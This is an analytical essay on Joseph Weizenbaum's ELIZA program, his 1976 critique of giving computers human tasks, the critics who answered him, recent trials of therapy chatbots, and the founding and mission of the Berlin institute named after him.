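# Joseph Weizenbaum's critique of AI and the institute named after him

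## Weizenbaum and the ELIZA program

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a German-American computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, and later became a prominent critic of artificial intelligence. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, even if computers can do them. The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, a publicly funded centre for research on digitalisation that opened in 2017, is named after him.

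Weizenbaum came from a Jewish family in Berlin that fled the Nazis in 1936 and settled in the United States. He studied mathematics, went into computing, and worked on automating banking at General Electric. In 1963 he moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he joined Project MAC. The project, funded mostly by the US Defense Department, developed time-sharing, which let many people use one large computer at once, each from their own typewriter. Weizenbaum created ELIZA during these years. He moved back to Berlin in 1996.

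### How ELIZA works

Weizenbaum's article *ELIZA*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in January 1966, described the program in enough detail for other programmers to build their own versions. ELIZA takes all its conversational material from a script, a separate list of keywords and rules, so a new script turns it into a different conversational partner. The most famous script, DOCTOR, makes ELIZA answer like a psychotherapist, but by 1966 there were also scripts in Welsh and German. Weizenbaum named the program after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a duchess, because users could teach it to speak better.

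ELIZA reads the typed line from left to right and looks up every word in the script's dictionary of keywords, which had about 50 entries in the largest script of the time. It also swaps pronouns as it reads, so "I" becomes "you", "my" becomes "your" and "you" becomes "I". When it reaches a comma or full stop, it discards everything after the mark if it has already found a keyword, and everything before the mark if it hasn't, so that only a single phrase or sentence is left to work on.

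Each keyword in ELIZA has a rank. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. If ELIZA always used the first one, it would just repeat the statement back, as in "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum therefore ranked "everybody" higher, having noticed that people who use the word usually have someone specific in mind. ELIZA can then reply, "Who in particular are you thinking of".

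Each keyword comes with decomposition rules, templates that the program tries in order until one fits. In a template, a zero stands for any number of words, and any other number stands for exactly that many. Each template has reassembly rules, skeleton replies with numbered gaps. The program fills each gap with the part of the user's sentence that has the same number.

Weizenbaum gave the example "It seems that you hate me". He asked the reader to imagine a foreigner who catches only the words "you" and "me" and wants to seem interested. The template (0 YOU 0 ME) splits the sentence into four parts, and the reassembly rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) inserts the third part, "hate", to produce the reply "What makes you think I hate you".

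| Part | Words typed | What becomes of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It seems that | dropped |
| 2 | you | becomes "I" |
| 3 | hate | goes into the gap marked 3 |
| 4 | me | becomes "you" |

The result is "What makes you think I hate you". The rule doesn't use the meaning of "hate", so it would turn "It seems that you owe money to me" into an equally grammatical sentence.

The DOCTOR script that Weizenbaum printed with the article differs slightly from this textbook version. Its template is (0 I 0 YOU) because ELIZA swaps the pronouns first. The template has seven reassembly rules, which ELIZA uses in rotation to avoid repetition, and "What makes you think" is the third. A user who typed the sentence at the start of a session would get "Why do you think I hate you". If the user left off the last word and typed "It seems that you hate", the template would not match, and ELIZA would use a rule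 that fits any sentence with the same keyword. That rule's first reply is "We were discussing you – not me".

When the input contains no keyword, ELIZA can use a stock remark such as "Please go on". Every script has a list of these. ELIZA can also return to something the user said earlier, because whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program makes a second reply from that sentence and stores it. The conversation in the 1966 article ends with one of these stored replies. The user types only "Bullies", which matches no keyword, and ELIZA asks whether that has to do with her boyfriend having made her come there, which she had mentioned near the beginning. The program had taken the oldest reply off its list, though the result looks like a therapist making a connection.

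The role of therapist was convenient because it hid the program's ignorance. The DOCTOR script imitates therapists of Carl Rogers's school, who repeat a patient's statements back to keep the patient talking. Weizenbaum pointed out that if someone tells a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" in return, that person will assume that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. In most other conversations, the remark would reveal the speaker's ignorance. Weizenbaum therefore did not have to store any facts about the world in the program, and the person at the typewriter had to make sense of the replies.

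### The evidence for the ELIZA effect

The "ELIZA effect", as it was later named, is people's tendency to credit a computer with understanding or feeling because of how it converses. The original evidence for it is a handful of anecdotes from Weizenbaum, who did not run a controlled study.

The best-known anecdote is about his secretary. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's secretary*, compared his tellings of it. In 1967 he wrote that she had watched him work on the program for a long time, knew that it was a machine, and one day asked to try it. After a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. In the 1976 book he told much the same story and concluded that short exposures to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In a recording that the radio programme 99% Invisible broadcast, the story begins differently, with Weizenbaum asking her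 into his office, sitting her down at the keyboard and looking over her shoulder while she types.

I think it matters that Weizenbaum was reading over his secretary's shoulder when she asked him to leave the room. An employee who starts typing something personal while her employer reads along has an ordinary reason to want him gone, whatever she thinks of the machine.

The request shows that she took the exchange seriously enough to want privacy, but not that she believed ELIZA understood her, let alone that she was delusional.

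Weizenbaum also reported in 1966 that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He did not say how many there were or what he had told them beforehand. He sketched experiments that could have settled the matter, in which the experimenter would tell some people that they were talking to a machine and let others believe that a human was at a second typewriter. The experimenter would then gradually make the program worse to see when people stopped believing it was human. Shrager (2024) notes in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum never carried out these experiments.

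The printed conversation is not a raw transcript either. In a March 1965 version that Berry and Ciston found in the MIT archives, the user hopes to get along with her father. In the printed version, she hopes to get along with her mother and has an extra line about needing help. Marino and Berry (2024) reported in *Reading ELIZA* that copies of the dialogue have handwritten corrections. They do not think that Weizenbaum made the dialogue up, and suspect that he used transcripts to tune the program. Later writers have often assumed, without good evidence, that the "young lady" in this conversation was the secretary. Berry and Ciston's research group had wondered whether either woman existed, but in August 2024 Berry and Ciston reported that they were now fairly certain of the secretary's name.

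Other researchers did study people talking to ELIZA. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel worked with the program and a related one from 1967 to 1969 but never published the research, which *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář et al., 2023) reconstructs. Garfinkel was interested in how ELIZA exploits the ordinary demands of conversation. People have to make sense of each other's remarks to talk at all, and they did the same with ELIZA's. Shrager likewise holds that the illusion comes from normal interpretation, not from a mental lapse. If that is right, the effect may well be as common as Weizenbaum feared, but he was wrong to call it a delusion.

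### The proposal to automate therapy

Some psychiatrists were enthusiastic about ELIZA. Kenneth Colby of Stanford had known Weizenbaum for years and had advised him on SLIP, the list-processing routines on which ELIZA runs. Colby had also worked at a big state psychiatric hospital, where patients were lucky to see a therapist even once a month, according to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*. He began to promote the idea that such a program could treat people cheaply, and that patients might speak more freely to a machine. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a network of therapy terminals in cities.

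In a 1972 interview that Berry and Ciston quote, Weizenbaum remembered the psychiatrists around Cambridge as "instant converts" who kept urging him to develop the program for their purposes. A group at Massachusetts General Hospital was more cautious and helped him resist the others.

The opening of the 1966 article helps explain his anger. Weizenbaum wrote that a program loses its magic once somebody explains it in plain language, that the observer then thinks "I could have written that", and that few programs needed such an explanation more than ELIZA. Colby knew the techniques firsthand but still wanted patients to use a program of this kind. Weizenbaum thought therapy was too intimate and too human for code, and he broadened this objection into a general moral argument in his 1976 book.

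Colby's argument from scarcity had some force, since many of those patients would otherwise have had hardly any therapy. But it needed evidence that talking to such a program helps people get better, and the stories about ELIZA show at most that people were willing to talk to it. Colby went on to write PARRY, a chatbot that imitates a person with paranoid schizophrenia, and later a program called "Overcoming Depression".

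### What the recovered source code changed

For half a century hardly anyone could check how the original ELIZA worked, because Weizenbaum had published the DOCTOR script but not the program that ran it. The programmer Bernie Cosell wrote a version in Lisp based on Weizenbaum's article, and it spread through universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Shrager wrote another in BASIC, which a hobbyist magazine printed in 1977, just as home computers went on sale. Most people encountered ELIZA through one of these versions or a copy of one, and assumed the therapist script was the whole program.

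In 2021 Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original program among Weizenbaum's papers, 411 lines in a language called MAD-SLIP. Lane, Hay and colleagues got it running in December 2024 on a simulated IBM 7094, the machine Weizenbaum had used (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025). They had to write a few missing functions and correct a one-character error, but 96% of the running code is identical to the printout. The program crashes if the user types a number. With the 1966 script, it reproduced the published conversation except in two places, where the script relies on functions that this earlier version lacks. ELIZA's half of that conversation is therefore genuine, even if Weizenbaum edited the human half.

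The printout contains a complete teaching mode, which Weizenbaum mentioned only in passing in his 1966 article. A user can type a plus sign to pause the conversation, add rules, replace replies or change a keyword's rank, and then resume under the new rules. Marino and Berry found that ELIZA splits a sentence at the word "but" just as it does at a comma. The article omits this detail, and the program would not reproduce the published conversation without it. The code also shows when ELIZA brings back a stored remark, which Weizenbaum had explained only by referring to "a certain counting mechanism".

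These finds led to *Inventing ELIZA* (2026), a book by eight authors. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) summarize the book and count at least five major versions of the program from 1965 onwards. They also list scripts unrelated to therapy: ARITHM taught mathematics, SPACKS dealt with Barry Spacks's poetry about Belsen, and another script parodied Nixon. Later versions could run several scripts at once, and MIT and Harvard used ELIZA for teaching. The code for these later versions is still missing.

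All this is hard to reconcile with the common story that Weizenbaum built ELIZA only to show how shallow conversation with a machine is. Shrager argues that he meant it as a platform for research on how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a computer prints. The article's full title describes ELIZA as a program "For the Study of Natural Language Communication Between Man And Machine". An unpublished outline with Weizenbaum's signature, also from the archives, plans experiments on people who feel understood when their partner has grasped only a fragment of what they said. His plans for ELIZA also went further than showing shallowness, since he wrote in 1966 that it should eventually build up a picture of the user's beliefs and detect contradictions in it.

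The common story has some basis. In 1962 Weizenbaum published "How to make a computer appear intelligent", a short article on a program for the board game gomoku. In it he proposed, with some scorn, measuring an AI programmer's success by the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by the time they take to catch on. Shrager does not deny the scorn, but he reads Weizenbaum as wanting to study the illusion because he distrusted it. This fits the documents better than the idea that Weizenbaum only wanted to debunk the illusion, but it remains a hypothesis about his intentions, since he never did the research.

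Weizenbaum's distrust already extended beyond chatbots in 1966. He wrote that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output, and that somebody had to judge each time whether to believe it. ELIZA showed how easily a program can create the illusion of understanding, and so perhaps of judgement that deserves belief. He warned that "a certain danger lurks there".

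## The argument of Computer Power and Human Reason

Ten years after the ELIZA article, Weizenbaum turned this warning into a book. Most of *Computer Power and Human Reason* is about how computers work, what AI researchers and psychologists had claimed about the mind, and why he thought them wrong. He left most of the moral argument to the last chapter. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, had misgivings about collapsing 280 pages into a few lines, but he reduced the book to two premises and a conclusion:

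1. It is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they have to ignore whatever in human experience no language can describe.
3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan, an AI researcher at Stanford, read Weizenbaum's conclusion as depending on a limit to what computers can understand. Weizenbaum believed in such a limit, but he also thought people should keep some tasks from computers even if computers could do them. Someone could disprove the limit by building a good enough computer, but that would not refute his claim about what people should do.

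### What computers cannot understand

Weizenbaum wrote in the book that he saw "no way to put a bound on" the intelligence a computer could in principle reach, but he argued that it would be a different kind of intelligence from ours. People learn about the world by growing up in a human body among other people, and a computer has to learn from other experiences. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, repeated his conclusion that a computer's intelligence must always be "alien" to ours in a certain range of human affairs.

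He also argued that the problems an organism faces largely make it what it is, and that human beings face problems "no machine could possibly be made to face". The physicist Daniel Greenberger quoted this passage when he defended the book in *Book-review complaint* (1977).

One of Weizenbaum's examples was the sentence "Will you come to dinner with me this evening?" He granted that a program like those of the AI researcher Roger Schank might represent its literal meaning, but he found it hard to see how such a program could understand it as a shy young man's longing for love. He added that this did not prove it impossible. More than twenty years later, in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, he gave the media scholar Bernhard Pörksen the simpler example of a hand on one's shoulder, which has meaning only in context.

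### What computers ought not to do

In a passage quoted in the essay *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but that "they ought not be given such tasks". He added that they might even reach correct decisions in some cases, but always on a basis that no human being should accept.

The book's subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*, is a safer guide to Weizenbaum's argument than the distinction between deciding and choosing that popular summaries often credit him with. Calculation is working out a result by rules, and judgment is weighing a matter as a person with a life and values. In the popular version, computers can decide but only people can choose. This does not fit the passage about judges well, since he lets computers make both "decisions" and "judgments" there.

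Weizenbaum explained his objection most fully for therapy, the use that Colby had proposed for programs like ELIZA. He replied that even if a machine "cured" people, prefrontal lobotomy does too, and one has to ask what harm the cure does to the patient and the surgeon. In his view, surgeons need some distance to cut into living flesh, but they should keep some sense of the patient as a whole person, and patients must never be led to see themselves as mere objects. Weizenbaum feared that therapy by computer would necessarily make patients see themselves that way, and that the image of human beings it spread would do too much harm to the whole culture.

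In the last chapter, Weizenbaum named applications that scientists should give up. He thought some ought to disgust every civilized person, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, which he saw as an attack on life itself. He felt the same about using computers in roles that call for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", including therapy. He also opposed work whose side effects people could neither reverse nor entirely foresee, and gave automatic speech recognition as an example. Downes, who writes about education and technology, finds these criteria weaker than Weizenbaum's general case for moral limits on science. Weizenbaum admitted that such judgements had moral force only for him.

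Elsewhere in the book he gave a more modest reason. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes him as saying that nobody yet knew how to give a machine wisdom, so "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" implies that this ban would lapse if somebody built a wise computer, whereas his objection to machine therapy would still stand.

### Instrumental reason and the technological fix

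Weizenbaum thought that people hand such tasks to computers because they have stopped asking what the tasks are for. He followed the philosopher Max Horkheimer in calling this habit instrumental reason, which means looking for the best means to a given end without asking whether the end is right. In *Schlecht gealtert* ("Aged badly"), the historian Philipp Sarasin (2022) traces the book's central thesis to Horkheimer and quotes the back cover of the German edition, where Weizenbaum insists that he is fighting the imperialism of instrumental reason, not reason itself.

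An example from the Vietnam War shows what he meant. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but thought moral objections were not enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead, according to University of St Andrews lecture slides on *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Their argument had shifted from whether to fight the war to how to fight it.

A technological fix is an attempt to solve a social problem by restating it as a technical one. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Myths and Criticism of Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term in the 1960s and favoured the method because he thought technical problems were easier to handle. Weizenbaum objected that the restatement hides the underlying conflict. In the 1980s he applied this to computers in schools. If a child cannot read, he said, somebody should first find out why.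 The child may come to school hungry, or live on a street so violent that reading seems useless. Those answers lead to an argument about poverty and who should pay to relieve it, which a school can avoid by buying computers. He also objected to using entire generations of schoolchildren as experimental subjects.

Weizenbaum thought that people had begun to see themselves as mechanisms before computers existed. He corresponded with Lewis Mumford, the American historian of technology, and drew on Mumford's account of the clock. Most tools extend a human muscle or sense, but the clock runs by itself and divides the day into units that nobody can feel. People began to eat at set times rather than when they were hungry. Weizenbaum considered this new reality poorer than the old one because it rested on a rejection of direct experience. Computers then "merely reinforced and amplified" the pressures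 that led people to see themselves as mechanisms, he wrote in a sentence quoted in *The Limits of Computation*.

### The computer as a conservative force

Weizenbaum thought the computer had mostly kept institutions as they were, although people usually describe it as revolutionary. His example was banking, which he knew from helping to design the Bank of America's computer system in the 1950s. American banks expected far more cheques than their clerks could process. He argued that computers let the banks carry on as before, when they might otherwise have had to decentralize or split up by region, which would have been a social invention.

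In the book he made the same claim about the United States as a whole, saying that the computer had arrived just in time to save social and political structures that might otherwise have been rebuilt or have collapsed. In a passage that *Eliza's world* quotes, he wrote that postwar society could have survived without computers, but that government and business embraced them so uncritically that they soon became essential. Once an institution had built computers into its vital parts, he argued, it could not remove them without wrecking itself.

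Weizenbaum had no evidence of what the banks would have done without computers. They could have hired more clerks or charged more for each cheque. The example shows that automation can relieve an institution of pressure to change, a weaker but useful claim. He went much further when he wrote that computers prop up the most reactionary ideas of the time, and Sarasin fairly calls the reasoning behind this more moral than empirical.

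### McCarthy and Buchanan

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and worked at Stanford's AI laboratory, titled his 1976 review of the book "An Unreasonable Book". He thought one of the book's main points was that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans. He also attributed the book to "new left" politics and warned outsiders that a struggle over appointments at MIT lay behind it. Weizenbaum replied in the SIGART Newsletter, a bulletin for AI researchers. He called the remark about appointments "bizarre and absurd" and pointed out that he had nowhere set a limit on computers' reasoning power, but confirmed that he thought there were tasks computers should not be programmed to do.

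McCarthy's best objection was about therapy. He could not see what would be wrong with a program that cured patients, and he wanted people to weigh the harms and benefits once such a program existed. Weizenbaum's comparison with lobotomy is a good but incomplete reply. It shows that a cure can do too much harm, but doctors could see what lobotomy did to patients. The harm Weizenbaum feared was a change in how patients, and eventually everyone, would think of human beings, and he gave no way of telling whether it had happened.

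McCarthy also observed that if nobody should do a task, computers should not do it either. Weizenbaum agreed, and later gave computer scientists a minimal rule, which Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) quotes: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". The rule does not settle the disputed cases, such as whether a machine should practise psychotherapy, because both men thought that people should practise it.

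Buchanan was more sympathetic, but doubted that "whole persons" was as clear an idea as Weizenbaum supposed. Voting, for example, treats people as anonymous units, and most of us want it to. He also pointed out that the argument, pushed far enough, makes even the worst human decision-maker preferable to the best program. His remedy was a competent manager who understands the basis of a program's decisions and is willing to override them, along with programs that can show their reasoning. Weizenbaum had devoted a chapter to programs so complex that nobody understands them, and Buchanan agreed that this was a serious shortcoming, though one researchers knew about.

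The book's attitude to giving reasons troubled Buchanan most. Some biologists had proposed halting certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and Weizenbaum asked why they felt they had to explain themselves. He wanted scientists to have the courage to say no when an "inner voice" told them something was wrong. Buchanan replied that nobody knows what another person's conscience says, so it is not very reassuring to hear that a scientist has consulted it. The public and its representatives need reasons to make decisions. This objection seems right, and it is stronger than McCarthy's complaints about politics, because Weizenbaum was asking a whole profession to renounce work on grounds he said were binding only on himself.

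Greenberger thought that McCarthy should not have reviewed the book for *Physics Today*, since it attacks his work. In Greenberger's reading, Weizenbaum also accused AI researchers of bad science because they denied that people have any attribute that a computer cannot model, a position that no fact could disprove. That is a fair complaint about slogans such as Marvin Minsky's description of the brain as "merely a meat machine", but not about the programs themselves, which anybody can test. Weizenbaum told Pörksen that he did not object to metaphors like Minsky's as scientific models, only to the claim that a human being is nothing more.

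### Lem and Sarasin

Sarasin reports that the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, who reviewed the book in 1980, was even harsher. Lem thought its discussion of AI was at about the level of Soviet debates twenty years earlier. He also argued that the political dangers lay in global power structures, not in the technology, so appeals to scientists' consciences were a distraction.

Weizenbaum's account of the banks is already about power, and he said that computers had amplified existing pressures. He and Lem agreed about the problem more than Lem acknowledged. Lem's objection is much stronger against Weizenbaum's remedy, because an army or a bank that wants a system can usually replace a programmer who refuses to build it. The book relies on individual courage, though Weizenbaum later helped found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and a similar German group, which gave objectors some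 allies.

Sarasin criticizes the book as sweeping and contradictory. Weizenbaum used ELIZA to show that the computer understands nothing and owes everything to its programmer, and then warned that it threatens human reason. But Sarasin largely answers the charge of contradiction himself when he describes the computer's power as projected, meaning that it has power over us because we attribute power to it. A computer can have that kind of power without understanding anything, so Weizenbaum's two claims do not contradict each other.

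Weizenbaum also called computers "autonomous", but Sarasin finds no argument for this beyond the fact that few people understand the programs. Using a tool we do not understand does not always mean surrendering our reason to it, but most tools do not recommend a prison sentence or a diagnosis. A judge who follows a recommendation she cannot check has given up part of her decision, even if the program has no will of its own.

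The charge of sweeping generalization is harder to answer. Weizenbaum wrote about "the computer" just as hobbyists in California were promoting small personal machines as a counterweight to the mainframes of IBM and the state. He cited the atomic bomb project as evidence that people could manage complex technical work without computers, but left out the many human calculators, mostly women, whom such projects employed. He also said little about the drudgery that computers spare people. Sarasin is less convincing when he attributes to Weizenbaum the claim that, partly for technical reasons, AI would never match human intelligence. Weizenbaum had explicitly refused to set a limit on machine intelligence.

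### The argument and the AI of 2026

As of late 2026, several of Weizenbaum's doubts about what computers could do are out of date. A current chatbot will explain that the dinner invitation may express a shy man's longing. AI systems have also proved mathematical theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. These abilities remove much of the practical support for his claim about understanding, though they don't refute his statement that machine intelligence has no known bound.

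Weizenbaum assumed that a computer would have to learn about human affairs from its own experiences. Language models learned from an enormous quantity of text by people who had bodies and childhoods, so they can describe loneliness well without having been lonely. Weizenbaum would say that describing loneliness is still different from having felt it, and he would be right. But he would now have to explain why the difference matters for a given task, since the description could be all that somebody needs.

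Of the objections Weizenbaum raised to particular kinds of research, the one to speech recognition has held up worst. He expected governments and other large organizations to use the technology for eavesdropping, and cited a 1975 newspaper report on how much international cable and telex traffic the US National Security Agency already intercepted. His fear was reasonable, but his ban would have denied deaf people the live captions they now read on their phones.

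The moral claim holds without these premises in some cases. A defendant has a reason to want a human judge even if a program would be more accurate, because a judge can be made to answer for the sentence, but someone who wants an X-ray read correctly has little reason to care who reads it. Buchanan's condition, that the person in charge should understand the basis of the program's decisions, is harder to meet than it was in 1976. Programmers wrote the rules of the programs of that time, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training. In November 2026 AI leaders argued publicly over whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, after Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should do so in many cases.

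Weizenbaum came to put little weight on what machines cannot do. He told Pörksen that there was little point in debating technical feasibility with AI enthusiasts, and that taking comfort in a computer's failures was a mistake because it still made the machine the measure of human dignity. This means that progress in AI does not undermine his position, but also that he needed a separate argument for each task he wanted to keep for people. He came closest to giving one for therapy.

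### The evidence on therapy

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reports the kind of trial that Colby's proposal needed. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, to either four weeks with a chatbot called Therabot (106 people) or a waiting list (104 people). After four weeks, scores on a depression questionnaire had fallen by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with the chatbot.

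The trial compared the chatbot only with a waiting list, which is easy to outperform, and staff monitored the conversations, so it does not show that a chatbot is as good as a therapist or safe without supervision. It is still much better evidence than anyone had in 1976, and it supports the point that mattered most to Colby, that a program can help people who would otherwise get no help.

Other chatbots have failed badly. *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers* (Moore et al., 2025) tested language models and commercial therapy chatbots on messages from imaginary patients. One message mentioned a lost job and then asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. A therapy chatbot offered sympathy and gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers. The models also expressed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia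 or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression.

These failures are a strong reason not to let such chatbots treat suicidal patients, but they barely support Weizenbaum's objection, which was meant to apply even to a machine that worked. He predicted that machine therapy would necessarily teach patients to see themselves as objects. The Therabot participants rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist, which is hard to reconcile with feeling like an object. Weizenbaum would probably have attributed these ratings to the ELIZA effect. High ratings can't show whether he was right, because patients could feel cared for and still come to think of themselves as machines in need of adjustment. A trial could test for that by asking patients how they see themselves before and after treatment and comparing their answers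 with those of patients who saw a human therapist.

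## The naming in 2017 and the institute's description of itself

Weizenbaum died nine years before the institute opened, and the plan for it came from the German federal government. In its Digital Agenda of 2014, the government announced a "German Internet Institute" to study the ethical, legal, economic and participatory aspects of the internet and digitalisation. The research ministry invited bids in 2015, according to *Das Weizenbaum-Institut*, a short paper by the institute on its future.

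### The competition and the opening

Five bids from across Germany reached the final round, and on 23 May 2017 the ministry chose the one from Berlin and Brandenburg. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *German Internet Institute* (2017), seven institutions had submitted it: Berlin's four universities, the University of Potsdam, the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, which coordinated the consortium. The institute's official title was then "Internet-Institut für die vernetzte Gesellschaft", or Internet Institute for the Networked Society.

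The institute opened that September with a ceremony at the Berlin University of the Arts, where the founders announced its final name, the Weizenbaum Institute for the Networked Society. In German, the only change was replacing "Internet" with "Weizenbaum". The federal ministry provided 50 million euros for the first five years, and the state of Berlin added 5.2 million for offices and furnishings, according to the Berlin University Alliance's *Guidelines for the Digital Transformation* (2017). The founders planned for about 100 researchers, many of them doctoral candidates or visiting fellows who would stay for a fixed period.

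### The reasons for the name

Johanna Wanka, the federal research minister, said at the opening that Weizenbaum was "both expert and professional doubter". She associated his name with curiosity, openness and critical thought. The Berlin University Alliance gave another reason for the name in its report on the ceremony, saying that Weizenbaum had warned, as artificial intelligence grew more powerful, that humans must always keep the power to make decisions.

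That is a loose summary of the 1976 argument. It is too broad because Weizenbaum wanted people to keep particular tasks, not every decision. It is also too weak, because it would allow a clinic to have a program conduct therapy as long as a psychiatrist approved each treatment plan, whereas Weizenbaum objected to the machine holding the conversation at all. His objection to automatic speech recognition also had little to do with who decides. The version from the opening is closer to Buchanan's remedy of a manager who can overrule the program.

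In *About Joseph Weizenbaum*, the Weizenbaum Institute says its founders were looking for a name that would fit the new institute's programme, and "the focus quickly turned to Joseph Weizenbaum". It describes his informed, value-based criticism and his call for a responsible approach to technology as a model for its work.

The press release of May 2017 mostly supports this order of events. On the day of the award, Jeanette Hofmann, the professor of internet policy who had coordinated the bid, already promised that the institute would strengthen "democratic self-determination". The institute now presents self-determination as one of its two guiding values and connects it with Weizenbaum, but the consortium had included it in the plan when the institute's title still contained "Internet".

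In the same press release, however, Jutta Allmendinger, the president of the WZB, described the consortium's approach as "very much in line with the philosophy of digital pioneer Joseph Weizenbaum". This was four months before the opening, so at least one leading member of the consortium had him in mind before the public knew the institute's name. Her remark doesn't show that she proposed the name, and neither the institute's account nor the two 2017 announcements identify who did or mention any other candidate.

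The institute also states that Weizenbaum was "instrumental in the development of the internet and artificial intelligence". ELIZA supports the claim about artificial intelligence. But the institute doesn't name anything he contributed to the internet, and neither does the Berlin University Alliance, which called him "a pioneer of the Internet" in 2017. His known technical work consists of the banking system, the SLIP routines and ELIZA. The nearest connection is the work on time-sharing at Project MAC. Time-sharing was loosely a forerunner of going online, but it did not connect computers in different places to each other. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn designed the protocols that do this on the internet. Unless somebody can point to a specific contribution, the internet claim looks like an exaggeration that suited an institute founded as the German Internet Institute.

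### The mission statement and the 1976 book

In *Our guiding principles*, the Weizenbaum Institute says it wants to help people understand digitalisation better and shape it "in a sustainable, self-determined and responsible manner". It examines digitalisation according to two values, digital self-determination and sustainability, "in the spirit of the institute's namesake". Digital self-determination means that people and societies keep control over how digital technology shapes their lives.

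This preserves part of the 1976 critique. An institute that measures technology against stated values has to ask about ends, at least in principle, and so avoids the habit that Weizenbaum called instrumental reason. The concern with self-determination also relates to his worry that institutions could no longer do without computers. The institute has lawyers, social scientists and designers work alongside computer scientists, which is a sensible precaution against the technological fix, because helping the child who cannot read, in Weizenbaum's example, requires someone who knows about poverty.

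Sustainability is less closely connected to Weizenbaum. The institute explains it through the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which date from 2015. The closest idea in the book is his opposition to research whose side effects people could neither reverse nor entirely foresee. Applying that idea to energy use and the climate is the institute's own extension, though he might well have approved.

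The phrase "responsible approach to technology" describes Weizenbaum's argument so broadly that it fits his opponents too. Colby surely thought it responsible to offer therapy by computer, and many people would now call McCarthy's weighing of harms and benefits a responsible approach. Weizenbaum thought some programs should not exist, however carefully people weighed their effects.

The mission statement omits this refusal. None of the institute's five working principles (interdisciplinarity, openness, participation, a long-term orientation and sustainability) covers the case in which researchers conclude that a system should not be built. The verb "shape", which recurs throughout the institute's descriptions of itself, makes that conclusion hard to express, since people can only shape a technology that somebody is going to build.

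The Weizenbaum Institute's brochure, *Das Weizenbaum-Institut* (2026), does open with this limit, in a quotation from Weizenbaum to the effect that, however intelligent machines become, certain acts of thought should be reserved for human beings. The quotation does not soften his position, but the brochure then moves on to staff numbers, publications and event series, without adopting the quotation as the institute's own view or suggesting which acts of thought it might cover.

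The institute has also dropped Weizenbaum's reliance on individual conscience, which is an improvement. Its job is to give the public reasons, which is what Buchanan had asked for. By its own count it has published more than 120 policy papers, expert reports and statements, including comments on the European Union's Digital Services Act and on how Germany should apply the AI Act. Its work on legislation also partly answers Lem's objection to relying on conscience, because a law binds every programmer, willing or not. The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring. If the institute wanted to pursue Weizenbaum's "ought not", it could argue for additions to that list.

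In practice, the institute is closer to using AI carefully than to refusing it. In 2025 it adopted a guideline on generative AI, appointed an AI officer and let 20 employees try ChatGPT for three months, according to its *Jahresbericht 2025*. Its research ethics commission, in place since 2024, carried out 31 reviews in 2025, but researchers submit their projects voluntarily.

### The research programme

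The institute had 21 research groups in its first five years. It closed them on schedule in 2022 and replaced them with a programme of four focus areas, outlined in its *Research for the Networked Society*. Each area began with four research groups and takes its theme from a conflict between social goals.

| Focus area | Conflict | One of its research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Digital technologies in society | Opportunities for participation and new inequalities | Well-being in the digital world |
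| Digital markets and public spheres on platforms | The common good and economic imperatives | Platform algorithms and digital propaganda |
| Organisation of knowledge | Openness and exclusivity | Working with artificial intelligence |
| Digital infrastructures in democracy | Security and freedom | Technology, power and domination |

A separate unit, the Weizenbaum Digital Science Center, serves all four areas. It runs the Weizenbaum Panel, a telephone survey of about 1,000 people that has tracked political participation in Germany every year since 2019. The directors intend to revise the whole programme every five years, and they set up research groups for five years at a time so the institute can follow changes in technology.

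Several groups work on questions that Weizenbaum would have recognised. The group on well-being is studying how using ChatGPT affects people's well-being and willingness to help others, effects of the kind he described in his stories about ELIZA but did not measure. Another group, on digitalisation, sustainability and participation, has criticised misleading stories about AI and argued for smaller systems that use fewer resources. This work is probably the closest in the programme to his call for restraint.

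Most of the programme, though, covers subjects he wrote little about in 1976, such as news on platforms, open science and data protection. The institute's framing matters more than its choice of topics. It presents its focus areas as conflicts, such as the one between security and freedom, that researchers can help to balance. Weizenbaum did not think any balance was possible for machine therapy, and a programme built on trade-offs has no obvious place for such a claim.

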